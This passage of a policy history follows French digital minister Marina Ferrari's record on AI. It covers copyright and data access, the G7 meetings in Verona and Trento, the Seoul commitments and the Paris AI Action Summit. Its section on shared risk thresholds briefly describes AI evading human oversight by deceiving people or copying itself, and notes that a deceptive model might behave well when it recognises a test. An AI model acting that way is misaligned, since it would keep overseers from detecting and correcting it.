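Ferrari gave her fullest views on data at the hearing of 13 March. When Julie Lechanteux, a deputy from the far-right National Rally, brought up the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, Ferrari replied that France and Europe had a major cultural interest in training their models on French and European data. She wanted a kind of marketplace where authors, other rights holders and the users of their works would agree on fair pay. According to the Assemblée nationale, she said it would be best organised at the European level.

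She said the AI Commission had reached a similar view in its report, whose chapter on copyright explains how such a market might work. Under a 2019 EU directive, developers may mine works they have obtained lawfully, even for profit, unless the owner opts out. An owner who opts out can negotiate a fee, but only if developers disclose what they use. The AI Commission therefore suggested a platform that could record opt-outs and licence terms. It also noted that a single work may add very little to a model while a large collection adds a great deal, which favours collective deals over individual ones.

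Ferrari's two aims can conflict. Each French publisher that opts out leaves less French material for training, and if prices rise too high, only the richest developers, most of them American, can pay. The Commission warned of both risks. Ferrari's preference for a European solution was reasonable, since the copyright exception is European law and developers could respond to a purely French charge by leaving out French works. But it delayed settling the hard question of price.

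The state has since made more progress on access than on payment. It funds a project in which Mistral, the consultancy Artefact and the testing company Giskard build models with the national library and the national audiovisual archive, according to the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). The project uses rights-free heritage material, so nobody has to agree a fee. Clara Chappaz and Rachida Dati, the Minister of Culture, launched talks between the AI and cultural sectors on 2 June 2025, almost fifteen months after the hearing (Chappaz, *Discours de Clara Chappaz*, 2025).

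Ferrari also wanted developers to have easier access to health data, despite patients' worries. She expected AI to have its strongest effects in health care and justice. She said the Commission's report would "surely" contain proposals on this access, which suggests she had not yet read that part. A single research project could need up to three prior authorisations, and the report recommended abolishing some of them. Ferrari said that a sovereign cloud would obviously have to hold the data, and that France was in intense talks to promote SecNumCloud, its security standard, across Europe. At the time, the state's Health Data Hub ran on Microsoft's cloud.

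When AI's energy use came up, Ferrari answered that more efficient technology would help and that new nuclear power would cover the need. By the Commission's figures, its 30,000 chips would use 110 gigawatt-hours a year, equal to 0.22 percent of France's electricity exports in 2023. Eleven months later, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle reported that 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity were already being connected to the grid. At full load all year, those centres would use about half as much electricity as France exported, net of imports, in 2024. Nuclear power is still an advantage for France, but its electricity surplus is less comfortable than it looked in March 2024.

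### Trust through use

In her speech at Artefact's conference on 5 June 2024, Ferrari said AI would not spread unless citizens believed in its benefits. She thought everyday uses and protection against misuse would build that trust. Her examples, as published by Artefact, were instant translation and tools that make digital services more accessible. She also expected AI to speed up the discovery of medicines and cut energy waste.

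Ferrari had reason to worry about public trust in AI. In a 2023 Ipsos survey that the AI Commission cited, 68 percent of French respondents wanted a pause in AI development. Familiarity probably reassures people about a translation app, whose mistakes usually do little harm and are often easy to notice.

Isabelle Périgault, a conservative deputy, had asked about enforcement at the March hearing. She said the cultural sector was seriously worried about transparency, and asked whether France would have a seat on the independent scientific panel advising the EU's AI Office. She also asked how the cultural industries would help make the Act's transparency rules work. The Assemblée nationale record contains no reply from Ferrari on either point.

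The AI Commission gave a commercial argument for testing AI systems before adopting them. Its members wrote that many markets could stay closed to these systems without accepted ways to evaluate them. They also cited an American lawyer who trusted ChatGPT too readily and did not realise that it had invented the cases it gave him. A tool that usually works well can make its users less careful about catching its errors. For hiring or medical diagnosis, where a job applicant or patient may never learn of an error, Périgault's order of priorities is safer than Ferrari's. Ferrari did not reject testing or rules, but she offered her audience no plan for either.

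### What France had carried out by 2026

The AI Commission had asked for a new national strategy by the end of June 2024. Macron announced one at the Paris summit in February 2025, and the government filled in the details over the following months, according to the Cour des comptes (2025), France's public audit office. By then Ferrari had left the digital post.

Some of the promised measures were in place by then. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, a meeting of ministers held on 6 February 2025, listed the nine university centres and a fourfold increase in public computing power. It had identified 35 sites for data centres and planned "AI cafés" across the country, public discussions of the kind the Commission had recommended. Training had progressed less, as the ministers counted just over 40,000 people a year, roughly Macron's starting figure, and kept 100,000 as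 the target.

France also created a national institute for AI evaluation and safety. The Prime Minister, François Bayrou, called it a first in Europe, although Britain had launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The French institute made testing more visible than it had been in Ferrari's speeches.

Public spending stayed far below the Commission's request. The ministers put the total since 2018 at 2.5 billion euros. A speaker in the National Assembly's economic affairs committee questioned that figure as too small during the 2025–26 session, according to the Assemblée nationale. In June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another 655 million euros and a chatbot for one million public servants, according to franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026). The two sums total less than an eighth of the 27 billion euros the Commission wanted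 over five years. The comparison is rough because the Commission also counted spending on hospitals and public services that may fall under other budgets.

Private companies promised much more, pledging 7 billion euros for AI at the Choose France investment summit in May 2024, during Ferrari's term. Microsoft alone announced 4 billion for France. On 9 February 2025 Macron announced private investments of 109 billion euros over the coming years, according to the business magazine Managers. Such investment can pay for data centres, but it does not replace the public money the Commission wanted for teachers, researchers and hospitals.

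## The G7, the Seoul summit and the preparations for Paris

Ferrari attended a G7 ministers' meeting in Verona on 14 March 2024, five weeks after her appointment. This is her only known appearance at an international meeting on AI, apart from EU meetings. There is no record of her attending the Seoul summit in May, and Macron assigned the preparations for the Paris summit to his own envoy.

### Verona and Trento

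The G7 is an informal group of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part. The Italian G7 Presidency's *Media Handbook* (2024) explains that the group has no permanent staff, so the country holding the yearly presidency sets the agenda. Italy invited industry and digital ministers to a joint meeting because it wanted new technology to make companies more productive. Adolfo Urso, the Italian industry minister, chaired a day on that subject in Verona. Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for technological innovation, chaired the next day in Trento, which dealt with AI in government and with the Hiroshima Process, the G7's programme for advanced AI.

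The evidence that Ferrari was in Verona comes from The River News, a small online outlet that lists her among the delegates. Her attendance is plausible, though her schedule was tight. According to the Assemblée nationale, her hearing in Paris had ended at 4:15 p.m. the previous day, and the Italians expected the heads of delegation at 8:15 a.m. Her junior rank was not unusual there. Although Germany sent its vice-chancellor, Robert Habeck, and Britain its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, Japan sent deputy ministers and the United States sent an adviser from the Commerce Department.

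It is unclear whether she went on to Trento. The Provincia autonoma di Trento's notice about the day, *G7 e intelligenza artificiale, il Trentino protagonista delle nuove frontiere* (2024), mentions the visiting delegations but names no foreign delegate. If she left after Verona, she missed the discussion that mattered more for AI governance. The other main subject in Trento was AI in public administration, which in France was the responsibility of Stanislas Guerini, the minister for the civil service.

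The Italian government's *G7* (2024) reports that the ministers adopted a joint declaration in Trento on 15 March. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), they endorsed an Italian proposal for a report, due by the end of the year, on what helps companies adopt AI and what prevents them. The report was to focus on small firms and collect case studies from all seven countries. The ministers also planned a toolkit to help public officials judge whether AI suits a given task, which skills they need and what policies should govern its use. The obstacles they named included tight budgets, poor data, untrained staff and AI systems that are unreliable or cannot be explained.

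In the declaration, the ministers also asked their competition authorities to watch the AI industry and act early against abuses. Competition in AI was already under debate in France, where deputies had spent the previous two weeks questioning Ferrari about Mistral's deal with Microsoft, but there is no sign that she or anyone else in the French delegation asked for this passage. The declaration credits its main new projects to the Italian presidency and none to France, and there is no published statement by Ferrari from the meeting.

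### The Hiroshima code

G7 leaders had launched the Hiroshima Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. Five months later they agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code calls for developers to test their models before release, watch for misuse afterwards, publish what the models can and cannot do, protect them against theft and work on ways to mark AI-generated content.

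The code included no way to check whether companies that had adopted it were following it. In Trento the ministers promised to develop "tools and mechanisms" for monitoring compliance, with help from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They also wanted more countries to support the process, and Japan launched a "friends group" for that purpose at an OECD meeting in Paris on 2 May.

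The monitoring took the form of a questionnaire in which companies describe how they assess risks, secure their models and report incidents. The OECD publishes their answers. According to the Italian government's *The G7 Tech and Digital Ministerial Meeting's Joint Statement*, the G7 had tested a pilot version by the time its digital ministers met again in Cernobbio in October 2024, where Italy also presented the finished public-sector toolkit. Ferrari had left the digital post three weeks earlier. The full questionnaire opened in February 2025, just before the Paris summit. The published answers are useful for comparing companies' claims about themselves, but nobody inspects the companies to confirm them.

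The business daily Il Sole 24 Ore found some of the commitments made in Trento vaguer than Italy had first intended. Its article, which SIVeMP Veneto reposted as *Intelligenza artificiale al G7 primo schema sull'uso nella Pa*, attributed this partly to a split between the Europeans, who had just adopted the AI Act, and the Americans and British, who preferred lighter rules. The ministers therefore agreed that their policies "may vary across G7 members" and promised to make them compatible.

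France stood somewhere between the two camps. In November 2023, it had joined Germany and Italy in proposing something close to a voluntary code for general-purpose models in the EU. The EU adopted binding rules instead, so France was now subject to the Act at home while supporting a code abroad that contained many of the same measures without penalties. The code added little to the law for the largest developers selling in Europe, but mattered more in countries that had no such law.

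The G7 has kept to the voluntary approach. Its digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, during France's presidency, according to their declaration. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* reports that the ministers welcomed a revised questionnaire and that France committed to starting further discussions with the OECD and others.

### Two days in Seoul

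The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 consisted of two meetings with different participants. On the first day, the leaders of a small group of countries met online. The Italian government's *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists France among them, alongside Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore, the United States, the EU and the two hosts, South Korea and Britain. Macron took part by video link from the Élysée Palace, according to Tegna (2024). That day he also held round tables there with AI specialists, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Yann LeCun of Meta, and announced new funding for AI training.

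The leaders named safety, innovation and inclusivity as the joint goals of AI governance. They also promised cooperation between the public bodies that study AI safety, although France did not create its own institute until 2025. On the same day, sixteen AI companies, including Mistral, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish, before the French summit, a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what point it would refuse to develop or release a model.

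Ministers met in person at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May. Twenty-seven countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China joined the discussions but did not sign, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

It is not clear who represented France. The statement opens with "We, the Ministers of" and a list of countries, but this does not prove that a French minister attended. The British government and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications both list France among the countries that adopted the statement, without naming a French delegate. Ferrari was the obvious choice given her portfolio, but a senior official or an ambassador could have attended instead.

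### The promise of shared thresholds

The Seoul Ministerial Statement went further than the Bletchley Declaration by committing its signatories to work out together at what point a frontier model's abilities would create severe risks if nobody took precautions. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, they described two such abilities. One was giving meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The other was evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying itself and adapting without permission. Governments were to develop proposals with companies, researchers and civil society for discussion before the summit in France.

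A threshold of this kind is a level of measured ability. For example, testers might compare how far untrained people get in planning a biological weapon with a model's help and with an internet search alone. If the difference exceeds an agreed level, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. The AI Act's threshold is instead an amount of computation, 10^25 operations. This is much easier to apply because a developer can estimate it in advance, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

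Agreeing on the level is hard because a low one will hold back useful models in biology and medicine, while a high one may lead governments to act too late. Evasion of oversight is even harder to test for, because a model capable of deceiving people might behave well when it recognises a test. In Seoul, the signatories agreed on a subject, two examples and a deadline they described as an ambition, but they set no levels.

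This was still a change of emphasis for France, whose AI Commission had played down the weapons risk two months earlier. The positions were compatible, because the Commission was describing existing models and the ministers were preparing for future ones. But France had now agreed to help define the danger, and as host of the next summit it would decide how much time governments spent on it.

Ferrari did not mention Seoul or the coming Paris summit in her answer to Paul Midy a week later, according to the Assemblée nationale, or in the 5 June speech that Artefact published. Midy had asked mainly about training, and Artefact's audience had come to hear about business. Even so, both were natural occasions for a digital minister to explain what France had just signed.

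### Who prepared the Paris summit

Anne Bouverot, co-chair of the AI Commission, led the preparations as Macron's special envoy. Her team divided the work into five themes, each with its own envoy: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Henri Verdier, the Foreign Ministry's ambassador for digital affairs, led the work on global governance. Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the French cybersecurity agency, led the work on trust, which included safety.

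A general secretariat handled the organisation. Its press office used a Foreign Ministry address, according to a French government notice. The Economy Ministry lent the secretariat a part-time budget adviser, Vincent Divry, from 22 July 2024. The order assigning him, the French Ministry of the Economy's *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024 portant désignation du conseiller budgétaire et financier* (2024), refers to a note from Le Maire, and the head of the ministry's financial control service signed the order on Le Maire's behalf. It does not mention Ferrari or her office.

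The order came two days after Macron accepted the government's resignation. A caretaker government may take routine decisions such as lending out a civil servant. Bouverot answered to the President, so she could carry on through the summer of 2024 regardless of who held the digital post.

That arrangement gave the digital minister a supporting role, and it continued after Ferrari left office. On 5 February 2025, the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee held a round table on the coming summit. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* lists the witnesses as a representative of Google France, a digital specialist from the Foreign Ministry and Bouverot. Clara Chappaz, by then the minister for AI, appeared before the same committee on 18 March, five weeks after the summit, according to the Assemblée nationale.

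There were good reasons to use an envoy: heads of government expect to deal with the President's own representative, and the summit touched on employment, culture and diplomacy, which lay outside Ferrari's portfolio. But the arrangement left parliament with no minister clearly responsible for what France did with the promises made in Seoul.

### From safety to action

The British had called their meeting at Bletchley the AI Safety Summit. The Koreans left "safety" out of the name and added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals. The UK government's release of 22 May 2024 already called the French meeting the "AI Action Summit", so France must have settled on the new name by then. The Economy Ministry's order of 18 July still refers to the 2025 "Sommet sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle", where *sécurité* can mean either safety or security. Officials had probably begun the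 paperwork under the old name and not changed it, so the order is weak evidence that the French were still undecided in July.

The new name came with a much wider programme. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) announced that governments, companies, researchers, campaign groups and artists would take part, and presented AI as an opportunity for health, education and work as well as a source of challenges. The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called for AI systems that "serve everyone" and preserve "our sovereignty". One organiser told Maddyness, a French start-up publication, that the event would mix diplomacy with the VivaTech fair and the Choose France investment summit.

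Critics thought safety had become one item among many. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and said the speed of the technology required governments to treat its risks with more urgency. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said the benefits discussed in Paris would materialise only if governments dealt realistically with the risks of frontier models. Amodei had a commercial interest in how governments treated his industry, but Bengio did not sell AI models. Both were asking for attention to dangers that France had recognised at Bletchley and Seoul.

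The organisers argued that AI was already affecting jobs, energy use and the distribution of power between countries, and that a summit about the most advanced models had little to offer countries without them. They could also point out that they had kept safety on the programme. Bengio's report came out on 29 January 2025, in time for the summit, as the governments had promised in Seoul, and Maddyness listed "AI risks and challenges" among the topics for the opening day.

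They were right that the earlier summits had been narrow. Including India as co-chair and bringing in poorer countries also gave any agreement a wider base. But this does not answer the critics on the thresholds. Governments had given themselves until the French summit to prepare proposals, and France could have scheduled a session on the thresholds while also adding the future of work to the agenda.

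Britain, like France, moved away from the word "safety". Three days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to emphasize its focus on crime and national security. The international network of such institutes has since dropped "safety" from its name too.

### What Paris produced

Macron and Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, chaired the summit at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025, as the encyclopedia entry *AI Action Summit* records. About sixty countries and international organisations, including China, India and the EU, signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They wanted to widen access to AI, avoid market concentration, protect workers and limit AI's energy use. The summit also launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI with an initial 400 million dollars, and a coalition on AI's environmental effects.

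The United States and Britain did not sign the statement, and their objections were nearly opposite. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned Europeans against excessive regulation. The British government said that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. More text on severe risks might have satisfied Britain, but it would hardly have persuaded Vance.

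In the Paris statement, the signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they set no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release and no new date for setting one. The change of government in Washington in January had made a joint text with the Americans much less likely. France was not solely to blame for the failure, but as host it had done little to raise the question with the other governments.

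Companies did better than governments. By the end of the summit, about a dozen had published safety frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Each company chose its own thresholds, tests and response, so the frameworks did not form a shared standard. Mistral, whose success Ferrari had defended in parliament, had not published a framework.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, later came closer to what the ministers had described in Seoul. It covers both weapons and loss of human control. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it must define levels of risk and explain what they will do when a model reaches each one. They still choose the levels, but the Commission's AI Office can question their choices. Mistral signed the code that month.
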